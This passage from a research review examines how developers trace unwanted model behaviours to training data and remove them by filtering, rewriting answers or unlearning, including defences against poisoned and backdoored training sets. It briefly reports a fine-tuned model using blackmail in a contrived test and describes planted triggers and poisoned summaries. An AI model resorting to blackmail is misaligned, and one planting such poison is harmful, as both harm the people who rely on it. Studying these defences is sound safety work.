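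The probe did best only with the largest changes, and switching 12,000 of its choices worked less well than switching random ones. Removing 3,000 pairs chosen by the judge, less than 1% of the data, cut the harmful rate by more than half. The gradient method did worse when it removed 30,000 pairs instead of 12,000, and Xiao and Aranguri suggest this is because gradient similarity becomes noisy further down the ranking. But the results for random removal also vary by more than the reported margins of about half a point. Those margins cover the choice of test prompts but not differences between training runs, so gaps of about one point are weak evidence of which method is best.

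Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with gradients and $500 with the judge. These figures exclude the cost of finding the 150 prompts used to build the probe. Xiao and Aranguri started from 8,000 candidates and had each of the two versions of the model answer every candidate 100 times with the added instruction and 100 times without it, which made 3.2 million answers to produce and score. The gradient method used the same 150 prompts, but the judge didn't need them.

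They also looked at which of the 20 models had written the accepted answers in the top 3,000 pairs. With the probe's ranking, deleting all the data from the four most over-represented models lowered the harmful rate to 2.33%. With a variant that compares each pair with the 150 prompts separately, deleting the data from the four models identified lowered the rate to 1.17%, an 85% reduction, without reducing mathematics performance. They didn't test deleting the data from four models chosen at random, so some of this drop may come from having less data.

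### Behaviours that survived filtering

Many of a model's behaviors appear during supervised fine-tuning, when it learns to imitate example answers to users' requests. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* found that versions of Gemini with only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning behaved much like the finished models on a range of safety tests. So the fine-tuning data is an obvious place to look for the source of an unwanted behavior.

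After their test with financial advice, Rosser and Lee applied the same methods to ordinary fine-tuning data for OLMo 3 7B. They chose seven behaviours that had become more common with fine-tuning: using bold text, presenting both sides of questions, citing ethical frameworks, leaning liberal, giving answers friendlier to the Chinese government, telling users that their feelings were valid, and refusing harmful requests while steering the user elsewhere. For each behaviour, they ranked about 25,000 training documents, removed the top 10% or 25%, retrained the model, and scored its answers to 100 questions.

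Removing the top-ranked documents generally worked no better than removing random ones. About 0.2% of the documents contained "valid" near a word such as "feeling" or "concern". A search that selects 10% of the documents for removal should easily be able to include those, but the retrained models told users that their feelings were valid just as often.

Removing documents that a probe had linked to ethical frameworks reduced that behaviour, but the retrained model had also lost most of the other behaviours and had barely learned to act as an assistant. A developer who measured only the target behaviour would have mistaken this for a success, even with a random control.

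Refusal was the exception, because removing the documents that the probe or the judge had chosen made the model refuse less often. Rosser and Lee confirmed the cause by adding documents instead of removing them. Training a model only on coding problems didn't make it refuse more, but the refusals came back when they added the top 25% of the refusal documents.

The model trained only on coding problems also helps explain the other failures. It picked up the liberal lean and the habit of presenting both sides, and, less strongly, the use of bold text and the validation of feelings. If coding problems alone can bring out a political lean, we shouldn't expect deleting political documents to remove it.

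Precision and recall require a set *H* of truly harmful documents, but there may be no such set for the liberal lean. Suppose that any 5,000 assistant-style documents are enough to produce the lean, and that the corpus contains 25,000 of them. A developer could then delete any three quarters of them and the lean would remain. By contrast, deleting every passage that states a planted false birthplace removes the source of that error.

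### Spread out, or already there?

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations. Fine-tuning may teach these behaviours through faint signals in nearly all the data, so that no small group of documents is responsible. Or the model may already have had the behaviours, as part of an assistant character that fine-tuning only brings out.

Other work gives some support to the idea of faint signals, at least for style. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) reports that influence on a text's style is typically spread across many training samples. Its method improved relative to a competing method as more samples were considered.

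Rosser and Lee lean towards the view that OLMo 3 already had the behaviours before fine-tuning. Its earlier "mid-training" stage uses 100 billion tokens, including instructions and worked reasoning, some of which overlap with the fine-tuning data. When they started the model's reply with the word "Okay", its behaviour moved towards that of the fine-tuned model without any further training. For some behaviours, this and similar corrections closed the whole gap.

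They also cut off answers from the developers' own fine-tuned model just before a behaviour appeared, then had both that model and the mid-trained one continue them. For most behaviours, the two models continued in similar ways. Fine-tuning seemed to have taught only refusal and the validation of feelings. But removal worked only for refusal, so filtering may not remove a behaviour even if it was taught recently.

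If mid-training is the problem, filtering should work better on a model that skipped it. Rosser and Lee tested this on the pretrained model, which needed four times as much fine-tuning to act as an assistant. Filtering worked somewhat better for the two behaviours they tested, especially for validation of feelings at the 10% cut, but they still considered the effect surprisingly small.

One reader who commented on the study suggested that the two explanations are the same, because scattered features of the text could all make one existing character more likely. On this view, deleting the obvious examples would leave enough of those features to select that character anyway. The researchers replied that a similar result elsewhere might come from subtle differences in meaning. For instance, an expert on Catholicism might notice that every document in a supposedly neutral set slightly favours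 it.

Another reader challenged the clearest single result, that the retrained model used bold just as often after Rosser and Lee deleted the bold markers from the training documents. In the reader's quick replication, done with an AI assistant, removing bold did reduce the model's use of it when the bold was removed from the right data and not only from the coding examples. The model in the replication also used bold in 69% of answers before fine-tuning, compared with 29% in the original, which left much less of an increase to explain. The reader cautioned that the replication could be wrong and asked for the code.

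To save computation, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned only a low-rank adapter, on a 1% sample of the data. Their model gave usable assistant answers 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the version its developers released. Such brief training is more likely to bring out existing behaviors than to teach new ones, so filtering may look less effective than it would be in full training. The study also covers only fine-tuning, so it doesn't test whether removing documents from pretraining would work.

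Removal may have worked for OLMo 2's harmful compliance because, unlike most of these behaviours, it was almost absent before the preference training and many of the top-ranked pairs directly rewarded it. Refusal, the one success on OLMo 3, also depended on specific documents.

### Replacing the answers instead of deleting them

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* trained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's fine-tuning data. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, the trained model often doubted that the year was 2026 and used blackmail in a contrived test scenario. When trained on OLMo's original answers to the same prompts, it mostly did neither.

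The team then looked at the 734 prompts for which either answer mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to these with OLMo's removed the confusion about the year, but deleting the same prompts had almost no effect. The results were similar for blackmail and the 540 prompts that involved role-play. The team says that when obvious examples are removed, adjacent behaviour "leaks in" from the other answers. They don't settle whether the model infers a whole character from those answers or generalises from milder cases.

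A search that scores documents by the effect of removing them would probably miss these prompts, even though the answers to them largely determine the behaviour. Google DeepMind argues that such scoring suits behaviours that depend on a few examples, but not behaviours that any large enough part of the data can cause.

Luo and colleagues studied replacement in more detail, using EK-FAC to find fine-tuning examples that affect whether a model abstains from answering unanswerable questions. In one such example, the question was whether two pieces of music were similar, and the answer in the training data was confident. The researchers selected the 2.5% of examples predicted to encourage abstention most and the 2.5% predicted to discourage it most. They then deleted each group, doubled its weight, or kept the questions and rewrote the answers.

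In all four models Luo and colleagues tested, deleting the examples they found or giving them extra weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to those predicted. Rewriting the answers in those examples as abstentions reliably made the models abstain more, and rewriting them as direct answers made the models abstain less. Both effects were much larger than those of rewriting random examples.

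They repeated the experiment on OLMo2-7B with refusals of harmful requests. The table gives scores on a test of harmful jailbreak prompts, where higher is safer. The model scored 0.792 with its training data unchanged.

| Change to the examples | Predicted to encourage refusal | Predicted to discourage refusal | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.763 |
| Given double weight | 0.779 | 0.784 | 0.793 |
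| Rewritten to refuse | 0.880 | 0.831 | 0.795 |
| Rewritten to comply | 0.334 | 0.471 | 0.346 |

The first two columns have identical scores, so the predictions did not hold for deletion. Rewriting examples to refuse worked better with examples chosen by EK-FAC than with random ones, but rewriting them to comply did nearly as much damage with random examples. The choice mattered more on HarmBench, another safety test, where rewriting examples to comply lowered the score from 0.841 to 0.631 with random examples and to 0.416 with those predicted to encourage refusal.

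Rosser and Lee reduced refusal by deleting training data, but Luo and colleagues could not. Rosser and Lee deleted 10% to 25% of the data, while Luo and colleagues deleted 2.5%. They also chose what to delete differently. Rosser and Lee found that probes and judges worked best for refusal, whereas Luo and colleagues used EK-FAC, which had also done poorly with the financial advice.

Rewriting lowered the model's score on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. The score fell from 0.516 to 0.252 when the examples predicted to encourage refusal were rewritten as refusals. Luo and colleagues attribute this to excessive refusal, but the score fell to the same 0.252 when those examples were rewritten to comply, so excessive refusal can't be the whole explanation.

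Deleting an example may not be enough, because the model can learn the same thing from others. Rewriting the example's answer, like switching its label, instead trains the model toward the opposite. But rewriting requires a better answer, which is easy to write when it is a refusal but not when the original is a false statement and nobody knows the correct one.

Unlearning also pushes a model away from the text in its forget set, so it might change a behaviour that deleting the text and retraining would not. Unlearning is usually judged by how closely the resulting model matches one retrained without the documents found. This measure is awkward for such behaviours because the retrained model would still have the unwanted behaviour, and an unlearned model that had lost it would match less closely.

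### Data that looks harmless

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from training data that doesn't mention it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues, in which a "teacher" model is told that it is obsessed with cats and then continues sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers sometimes becomes fond of cats. A keyword search of the numbers would find nothing about cats, and a judge reading them would have no reason to flag any.

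The same can happen with ordinary prose. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), student models trained on faithful paraphrases written by a teacher model that preferred a particular animal. The students' preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to that preference, and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted it. These effects persisted even with strict checks that the paraphrases were accurate.

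Attribution methods that use gradients or activations could in principle detect signals that a reader can't see, but *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) answers "Not Reliably" in its full title.

It is unclear how often subliminal learning occurs outside such experiments. The evidence comes mainly from teachers and students that are copies of the same model. Results are mixed when the two are different models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to training with low-rank adapters, which Rosser and Lee used. If that is right, faint signals might matter more in their experiment than in full fine-tuning. Google DeepMind considers subliminal learning an unlikely explanation for the traits it studied, because those traits passed between two Gemini models that started from different parameters.

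A developer may know where a piece of data came from even when reading it doesn't reveal a problem. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests tracking which model produced each piece of data and testing that model for unwanted traits. Xiao and Aranguri got their largest reduction from a similar step, deleting everything that four of the twenty source models had written.

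## Does unlearning work when an attribution method chooses the data?

RESTOR's forget sets were perfect by design, but a developer who relies on attribution has to unlearn whatever the search returns, including any mistakes. Four studies start with a model's behaviour, use attribution to find the training data behind it, and then change the model based on the results. Their datasets range from 50,000 small images to a sample of a pretraining corpus.

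As in the retraining tests, a random forget set of equal size is a useful control. Unlearning a perfectly labelled set would also show how much the search's mistakes worsen the result. Of the four studies, only the one on OLMo 3 reports the random control, and none includes the perfectly labelled set in its main results.

### Tracing one misclassified image

*Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024; not the RepT team) studies image classifiers trained on poisoned data, in which an attacker has planted harmful examples. An attacker might add a small patch to some training pictures of dogs and label them as ships. The model still recognises ordinary dogs but calls any dog with the patch a ship. The defender starts from one misclassified picture and knows nothing about the patch.

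Ranking the training images by their influence on the wrong prediction is too imprecise a way to choose what to unlearn. In one test with 500 poisoned images among 50,000, EK-FAC found all of them, but at a precision of 2.9%, so it must have flagged about 17,000 images.

Delta-Influence instead measures how each score changes when the defender alters the misclassified picture. Let $I(i,z)$ be the influence of training image *i* on the prediction for picture *z* with its wrong label. The defender blurs, rotates or recolours the picture, pairs it with a random label, and computes

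$$\Delta_{ij}=I(i,g_j(z))-I(i,z),$$

where $g_j$ is the *j*-th such transformation. The poisoned images supported the answer "ship" for a picture with the patch. They don't support a random label for the altered picture, so their scores drop sharply under nearly every transformation. Scores for clean images change less, or in no consistent direction. The method flags an image if its score falls by more than a set threshold in all but a few of the transformations.

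Li and colleagues tried three attacks on two standard image collections. The frequency trigger spreads a faint pattern over the whole image and changes the label, BadNet adds a visible patch and changes the label, and Witches' Brew adds a faint pattern but keeps the correct label.

| Data and attack | EK-FAC recall | EK-FAC precision | Delta-Influence recall | Delta-Influence precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
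| CIFAR-10, frequency trigger | 100% | 2.9% | 100% | 13.3% |
| CIFAR-10, Witches' Brew | 17.4% | 0.8% | 19.4% | 3.3% |
| CIFAR-10, BadNet | 67.1% | 2.8% | 99.1% | 17.6% |
| CIFAR-100, frequency trigger | 96.8% | 0.9% | 100% | 2.9% |
| CIFAR-100, Witches' Brew | 47.2% | 0.4% | 62.4% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-100, BadNet | 70.0% | 3.2% | 96.9% | 37.3% |

Retraining without the images that Delta-Influence flagged reduced the attack's success rate to below 5% in all six cases, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary images, even though most of the flagged images were clean. Retraining without the images that EK-FAC flagged succeeded in three of the six.

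The choice of unlearning method also mattered. Continuing to train the model without the flagged images worked about as well as retraining and took less compute. SCRUB, which uses gradient ascent, also removed the attacks but lowered accuracy, which Li and colleagues attribute to the clean images in the forget set. The same problem may arise in language models, where gradient ascent and related methods are the usual choice.

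Against the Witches' Brew attack on CIFAR-10, the method found only 19.4% of the poisoned images, yet retraining without the flagged set stopped the attack completely. Retraining without the other 80.6% left the attack fully effective. Li and colleagues conclude that a few poisoned images cause nearly all of the attack's effect. But at a precision of 3.3%, the flagged set also contained roughly 2,800 clean images, while the other set contained none. Removing those clean images may have helped stop the attack, and retraining without a random set of the same size would have helped test this.

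A developer who has been tipped off about one bad training example could start the search there, but this was less reliable than starting from a wrong prediction. Against the Witches' Brew attack, it worked on CIFAR-100, but on CIFAR-10 it found 8.4% of the poisoned images and left the attack intact.

The same idea might work for text. One could replace "the United States" with random countries in the answer about Mandela, reword the question, and look for passages whose influence drops sharply. Li and colleagues tested only images, and they used a small validation set to choose thresholds that balanced detection against false alarms. A developer facing an unknown problem may have no labelled examples to build such a set.

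### Attribution as a first filter

In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) applied attribution and gradient ascent to language models that summarise documents. They fine-tuned nine models on news, encyclopaedia and scientific texts after poisoning some of the summaries. Some poisoned summaries reversed the document's sentiment, some added toxic language or demographic bias, and some changed a single fact, such as a name, date or number.

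Their method has three steps:

1. It estimates the influence of each training example on 1,000 clean validation documents and keeps the 20% with the largest scores, positive or negative.
2. It runs four automatic checks on these candidates, one for each kind of attack, and flags any example that fails one of them. The check for altered facts measures whether the document supports the summary.
3. It applies GA to the flagged examples for at most 50 small steps of 16 examples each, and stops early if the quality of ordinary summaries falls too far.

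Ranking the data by influence puts most of the poison near the top. With 10% of the data poisoned, the top fifth of the ranking contained 74% to 81% of the altered facts, depending on the model, compared with about 20% expected in a random fifth. But automatic checks then select what to unlearn, and they are designed in advance for particular kinds of attack. The fine-tuning sets had at most 30,000 examples, so one could run the checks on all of them. The main results don't include that comparison, so it is unclear how much attribution contributed.

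Thota and Nilizadeh report that GA gave an average recovery of 85.3%, and 85.6% for altered facts. Recovery here means the share of poisoned examples whose unwanted behaviour no longer appears, not the share of lost accuracy that returns. Choosing the data with TracIn, an older attribution method that compares gradients at several checkpoints, gave 68.0%. Retraining without the flagged examples gave 100% but took 18 minutes on average, compared with 14 for GA. Poisoning had also made the models copy more sentences from the documents, and GA largely reversed this.

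These figures need some caution. For BART-Large, one of the models, the top fifth contained 86% of the sentiment attacks, but the reported recall after filtering is 93%. Filtering can only discard candidates, so recall can't rise above 86%. Similar inconsistencies appear throughout the detection results. For example, recovery under the standard attack at 10% poisoning is 85.3% in one comparison and 90.5% in another. The same kinds of automatic check were also used to select the examples and judge the repaired models, so both steps could miss the same error.

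Even if the 85.6% for altered facts is right, it concerns a different problem from Mandela's birthplace. Each poisoned summary came with the document it contradicted, so the error was easy to check, whereas a false web page comes with no such document. The models had also learned to misreport a text they were given, which may be easier to undo than a false belief about the world.

### Penalising toxic words

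Toxic language in an ordinary web corpus is a harder target because nobody planted it. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) first tested standard influence functions. They trained Pythia-160M, a small language model, on a billion tokens of web text, and used EK-FAC to find the training examples that most influenced a large set of toxic completions. They then retrained the model from scratch without those examples. Removing up to 10% of the data lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half lowered it by 33% but raised the model's perplexity by 21%.

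Coalson and colleagues found that the high-scoring documents often contained common tokens unrelated to toxicity, such as punctuation and "the". Scoring whole documents also caused the dilution that Yu and colleagues later measured on invented facts.

IF-Guide therefore scores single tokens and subtracts their influence on harmless completions. Let $\bar g_{\text{toxic}}$ and $\bar g_{\text{safe}}$ be the average gradients of the model's loss on toxic and on harmless completions. Token *j* of document *i* gets the score

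$$S_{ij}=(\bar g_{\text{toxic}}-\bar g_{\text{safe}})^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla\ell(x_{ij}).$$

A token such as "the" supports both kinds of completion about equally, so its score should be close to zero. Taking the highest-scoring tokens directly still didn't work well. The method instead ranks documents by how many tokens in the top 1% they contain and by those tokens' total score. It selects these tokens and their immediate neighbours from each document in that order, until it has selected 2% of the corpus.

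The model then trains on the whole corpus with a changed loss. If $T_i$ is the set of selected tokens in document *i*, the loss for that document is

$$-\sum_{j\notin T_i}\log p_\theta(x_{ij}\mid x_{i,<j})+\lambda\sum_{j\in T_i}\log p_\theta(x_{ij}\mid x_{i,<j}).$$

The first sum is ordinary training, and the second is gradient ascent on the selected tokens. IF-Guide prevents the model from learning toxic language by applying during training the same gradient ascent that GA applies to a finished model.

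To measure toxicity, Coalson and colleagues generated 25 completions for each test prompt and counted the prompts with at least one toxic completion.

| Training | Pythia-1B: toxic | Pythia-1B: perplexity | Llama-3.2-1B: toxic | Llama-3.2-1B: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 59.1% | 18.7 | 59.3% | 17.8 |
| Banned words filtered out | 44.8% | 18.5 | 42.2% | 17.8 |
| Toxic text filtered out by a classifier | 35.7% | 18.6 | 35.0% | 17.7 |
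| IF-Guide | 6.5% | 22.2 | 8.5% | 23.0 |

The fall in toxicity is large, but the models also became worse at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity rose by 19% for Pythia-1B and 29% for Llama-3.2-1B. The classifier in the third row also judged the completions, which should favour that row, and it chose the toxic examples that IF-Guide started from. With a different classifier, built to detect subtler toxicity, IF-Guide lowered the rate for Pythia-1B from 56.3% to 23.0%, a smaller drop but still more than either filter achieved.

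Filtering only withholds text from the model, whereas IF-Guide trains against it, so the results in the table depend both on how well each method finds toxic text and on what it does with that text. A test on Pythia-410M separates the two effects. Without intervention, 57.5% of prompts produced a toxic completion. When the model merely skipped the selected tokens (λ = 0), the rate was 26%, compared with 33% for the classifier filter. When it trained against them (λ = 1), the rate fell to 9%. Most of the improvement therefore came from leaving out the right 2% of tokens, and the classifier found nearly as good a set of data to leave out. Training against the text that the classifier flagged would be a fairer comparison for the full method. Training against random tokens would also be a fairer comparison, because the penalty itself could change what a model writes.

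The method is also sensitive to its settings. Selecting one neighbour on each side of a toxic token gave the 9% result, but selecting none gave 43% and two gave 45%. With λ above 1, training broke down and the models repeated tokens endlessly.

Coalson and colleagues also used the changed loss to fine-tune finished models, which is closer to unlearning. The number of prompts with toxic completions fell by a factor of 3.9 to 8.3, and perplexity rose by at most 0.5%. One of these models, Pythia-2.8B, was trained on a different corpus, the Pile, so the tokens they trained against didn't come from its own training run, although the two corpora may share some pages. It seems that developers can reduce toxicity by training against similar text, without finding the documents responsible.

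Scoring a billion tokens with a 1B model took 145 hours on one high-end processor. Using Pythia-160M to choose the tokens for larger models, and reducing the computation in other ways, cut this to 7.5 hours with similar results. Coalson and colleagues say the method is still impractical for commercial models, which train on trillions of tokens.

### Documents from a pretraining corpus

The study closest to a real pretraining corpus, *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), tried to remove a useful ability. It examined which parts of OLMo 3 7B's corpus the model draws on for different kinds of reasoning. It used unlearning to test the localisation rather than to repair the model, so a fall in accuracy would show that the right documents had been found.

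They sorted 5.68 million documents from the corpus by 24 topics and 24 formats, which gave 576 groups of up to 10,000 documents each. They used TrackStar to score every document against four multiple-choice tests, then averaged the scores within each group because they considered single-document scores too noisy. If the errors in 10,000 scores were independent, the typical error of their average would be a hundredth of that of a single score.

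The resulting map for SocialIQA, a test about people's motives and reactions in everyday situations, differs from those for the other three tests. The most helpful group for SocialIQA is, unexpectedly, texts about literature in the format of customer support. This group's average score was 16 standard deviations above the mean for SocialIQA but 7.3 below it for MMLU's social science questions.

According to the paper's statistics, the forget sets consisted of individual documents, although the project page by Matlin and colleagues describes the next step as unlearning the high-influence groups. Within each of the 24 topics, the researchers unlearned the 200 documents with the highest scores for a test, and separately 200 random documents from the same topic. They did this three times per topic with a method that combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on a retain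 set. The table shows how much more accuracy the model lost after unlearning the high-scoring documents than after unlearning the random ones.

| Test | Median extra loss (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 | 1.30 to 2.20 |
| MMLU, science and technology | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU, social sciences | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

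The choice of documents clearly mattered for SocialIQA, where the original model scored 80.3%. It made little or no difference on the two MMLU tests, and on ARC-Challenge the random documents did slightly more damage. Since the control documents came from the same topics, topic alone can't explain the SocialIQA result.

The experiment provides less evidence about the map. Matlin and colleagues never unlearned any of the 576 groups separately, and their one clear success used the single-document scores that they had called too noisy. Unlearning 200 documents together may average out some of that noise. In a separate test, unlearning 2,000 random documents from the whole corpus did about as much damage as unlearning 2,000 from a typical topic, and on ARC-Challenge it did more. Choosing the topic with the highest average score also didn't reliably confine the damage to the intended test. It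 confined the damage better than taking the highest-scoring documents from any topic on at most one of the three tests where the damage was large enough to compare.

According to the revised paper's abstract, unlearning was also selective in two other open models, but each model had its own map. So a developer couldn't assume that a map made for OLMo 3 shows where another model learned something.

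### False facts in a real corpus

Unlearning with attribution was less complete on larger, messier data. On 50,000 images, attribution followed by retraining removed planted attacks almost entirely. On fine-tuning sets of up to 30,000 summaries, attribution with extra checks followed by GA removed most of the planted behaviour, if the reported figures hold. On a billion tokens of web text, unlearning with attribution greatly reduced toxicity but made the models less fluent. On a sample of a pretraining corpus, it lowered one test score by 1.6 points more than unlearning randomly chosen data did.

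None of these experiments traced a false belief to the pretraining documents behind it, unlearned them and checked whether the model recovered the true answer. Toxicity and social reasoning are also easier to change, because so much text contributes to them that unlearning can have an effect even if the search misses much of it. Correcting a false belief about where someone was born requires finding the particular passages responsible.

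A direct test would scatter RESTOR's false passages through an open corpus before pretraining, trace the model's wrong answers back to training documents, and unlearn those documents. It would compare the result with unlearning random documents and with unlearning exactly the planted passages. The search would have to cover far more of the corpus than the study of OLMo 3 did. That study used about 37,000 processor-hours, presumably mostly for attribution and unlearning, but sampled only about 0.45% of the corpus's 1.26 billion documents. If sixty documents repeated a false birthplace, a random sample of that size would miss all of them about three times out of four.

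## What happens when part of the harmful data is missed?

A search through a billion documents will almost certainly miss some of the harmful ones. Experiments on incomplete forget sets have produced seemingly conflicting results about how much this matters. In some, unlearning fails when a fifth of the harmful data is missed, while in others it works as well with 5% of the forget set as with all of it.

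### A few leftovers can undo the repair

Goel and colleagues call this problem corrective unlearning. The developer has found only a fraction α of the manipulated data, and the rest remains undetected in the retain set. The goal is to restore correct answers on the inputs the manipulation affects while keeping the model accurate elsewhere. Goel and colleagues assume that the examples found are a random sample of the manipulated ones, as they would be if someone had carefully checked a random part of the training data.

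Their main tests used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. In one test, they turned about three pixels white in the corner of 500 images and gave all 500 the same label, so the model learned to apply that label to any image with the white pixels. In the other, they swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs, creating 5,000 wrong labels. They then varied α from 10% to 100% and compared five repairs, including retraining from scratch without the identified images.

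Against the white-pixel trigger, retraining brought no improvement when the developer had identified less than 80% of the poisoned images, and even 80% was not enough to remove the effect. At that point the training data still contains

$$(1-0.8)\times 500=100\ \text{poisoned images},\qquad \frac{100}{50{,}000}=0.2\%.$$

A hundred images are apparently enough to teach a model the trigger. When Goel and colleagues poisoned only 0.2% of the images from the start, they saw similar trends.

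With the swapped labels, retraining improved the model steadily as α rose. A likely reason is that the mislabelled cats compete with correctly labelled ones. Of the 5,000 cats, 2,500 carry the label "dog". If the developer removes a fraction α of these, the share of the remaining cats with a wrong label is

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{2-\alpha},$$

which falls from 50% at α = 0 to 33% at α = 50% and 17% at α = 80%. Each deletion shifts the balance towards the right label. The trigger has no such competition, because every image with the white pixels carries the attacker's label, however many of them the developer deletes.

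If the same holds for text, the effect of an incomplete search should depend on what else the corpus contains. Most corpora state Mandela's real birthplace many times, so removing each false passage should help a little. If the falsehood is about an obscure person, the corpus may not contain the correct fact at all, and a few leftover passages could be enough for the model to learn the falsehood again.

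Which examples the search misses may also matter. Goel and colleagues drew the identified images at random. If a search found the most damaging images first, unlearning might succeed with a smaller share identified.

### Weakening the responsible weights

One of the five methods, selective synaptic dampening, removed the trigger with just 10% of the poisoned images identified. Foster and colleagues developed it for privacy requests. It shrinks the parameters that matter much more to the forget set than to the retain set, without retraining the model.

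The method first estimates how sensitive the loss is to each parameter, using the average squared gradient over a set of examples. Let $I_{F,i}$ be this estimate for parameter *i* on the forget set and $I_{R,i}$ the estimate on the retain set. Then

$$\theta_i\leftarrow\begin{cases}\min\!\left(\lambda\,\dfrac{I_{R,i}}{I_{F,i}},\,1\right)\theta_i & \text{if } I_{F,i}>\tau\, I_{R,i},\\[2mm]\theta_i & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

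The threshold τ determines how many parameters change, and λ sets how much they shrink. With τ = 10 and λ = 1, a parameter that matters 800 times more to the forget set shrinks to 1/800 of its value, while one that matters five times more is unchanged.

The undiscovered poison in the retain set could in principle protect the trigger from removal, because it makes the same parameters look important for the retain set too. But at α = 10%, it makes up only 450 of the 49,950 retained images, less than 1%, so it hardly affects the average importance. The method also never trains the model on these images, so the model can't relearn the trigger from them.

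Dampening failed completely on the swapped labels. Goel and colleagues suspected that a trigger depends on a few parameters, whereas confusion between two classes is spread over many. When they compared importance ratios, they found a few extreme values for the trigger, some around 800, but none above 200 for the confusion. The number of missed examples can't explain the failure, because dampening failed both on CIFAR-10, where they made up about 9% of the retain set, and on CIFAR-100, where they made up only 0.9%.

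A false birthplace might resemble either case. RESTOR's passages damaged answers about people they never mentioned, which suggests that the effect is widely spread and would be hard to remove by dampening.

The method also reduced accuracy on images without the trigger, by an average of 8.9 points on CIFAR-10 (from 90.5%) and 3.3 points on CIFAR-100 (from 73.8%). The other four methods left accuracy the same or slightly higher in the trigger tests. Dampening was by far the fastest, taking under two minutes compared with 50 for retraining, but its results depended heavily on the settings. For each value of α, Goel and colleagues tried 50 combinations and chose the one with the best average of validation accuracy and the share of identified images whose predicted class had changed.

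When unlearning moves a model away from a wrong label, its new prediction may still be wrong, unless there are only two classes. Goel and colleagues tested the two-class case on medical images labelled as showing cancer or not. SCRUB, the method based on gradient ascent, had done poorly with ten or more classes but did much better here, even when much of the poison was unidentified. With two classes, moving away from the wrong label leaves only the right one. This wouldn't help with a false statement about someone's birthplace, because the model could replace it with many other wrong answers.

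### Later methods for incomplete lists

In *Potion*, Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) tried to make dampening less destructive. They suspect that most of the damage comes from errors in the importance estimates. If the estimate for the retain set is mistakenly close to zero, the ratio becomes very large and the method shrinks a parameter the model needs.

An earlier variant of dampening estimated importance from the gradient of the squared size of the model's output. For an output of size *n*, this gradient is

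$$\frac{\partial n^2}{\partial\theta_i}=2n\,\frac{\partial n}{\partial\theta_i},$$

so examples with large outputs count for more, and extreme values become more extreme. Schoepf and colleagues leave out the square. They also choose the settings differently, by measuring how far unlearning lowers the model's accuracy on the known poison, with its false labels, and then allowing for some extra forgetting to cover the poison nobody found.

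They poisoned 0.2%, 1% or 2% of the images in both CIFAR collections and tested their method with anywhere from one to all of the poisoned images identified. On average, it restored the correct answer for 93.7% of the poisoned images, compared with 83.4% for the original dampening and 40.7% for retraining. The average loss of accuracy was 1.4 points, down from 5.7 with the original dampening. The retraining average includes runs in which the developer had found most or all of the poison, so it overstates how well retraining works with an incomplete list.

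RELOAD, from Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, started from a different problem. A company that must keep a person's records in order to unlearn them exposes that person to data breaches in the meantime. RELOAD therefore works without the forget set. It saves the gradient of the loss on all the training data at the end of training, and later subtracts the gradient on the retain set:

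$$\nabla L(D_F)=\nabla L(D)-\nabla L(D_R).$$

The difference is the gradient on the deleted data. RELOAD takes one step of gradient ascent with it, resets the parameters that seem to hold the most information about the deleted data, and fine-tunes the model on the retain set. It resets parameters whose gradient from the deleted data is small relative to the total, because a small gradient suggests that the parameter already fits that data well. Dampening selects parameters in almost the opposite way.

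RELOAD restored high accuracy on images with the trigger when CIFAR-10 contained 100 poisoned images and the developer had identified only ten of them. This is surprising, because its last step trains on the other ninety, and Schoepf and colleagues blame this kind of training for SCRUB's failure. Perhaps a short round of fine-tuning on ninety poisoned images is too little for the model to learn the trigger, in which case RELOAD might do worse against a larger attack.

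On CIFAR-100, Bad Teacher outperformed RELOAD but required much more computation. Bad Teacher trains the model to imitate an untrained network on the forget set and the original model on everything else. Goel and colleagues had found that it performed poorly against both of their manipulations, so the ranking of methods evidently depends on the details of the test.

Unlearning can fail even when all the harmful data has been found. *MUBox* (2025), a comparison of unlearning methods for image classifiers, assumes the developer has identified all the poisoned data, yet its results still varied considerably with the type and setting of the attack. One method, PGU, could no longer preserve the model's accuracy when the number of mislabelled images to unlearn rose from 2,500 to 5,000. Newatia and colleagues cite work by Pawelczyk and colleagues (2025) as evidence that existing methods also fail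 against adversarial corruption and large-scale poisoning.

### When a small sample is enough

Work on hazardous knowledge suggests the opposite. In *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025) unlearned random parts of the forget sets in WMDP and MUSE. A coreset is a small part of a dataset that works as well as the whole. The table shows the accuracy of Zephyr, a 7B model, on WMDP's questions, where guessing would score 25%.

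| Subject and method | Before | Full forget set | Random 10% | Random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, RMU | 64.7 | 30.5 | 27.6 | 28.0 |
| Biology, NPO | 64.7 | 25.9 | 25.5 | 27.5 |
| Cybersecurity, RMU | 44.5 | 26.4 | 26.0 | 26.7 |
| Cybersecurity, NPO | 44.5 | 31.8 | 31.8 | 32.8 |

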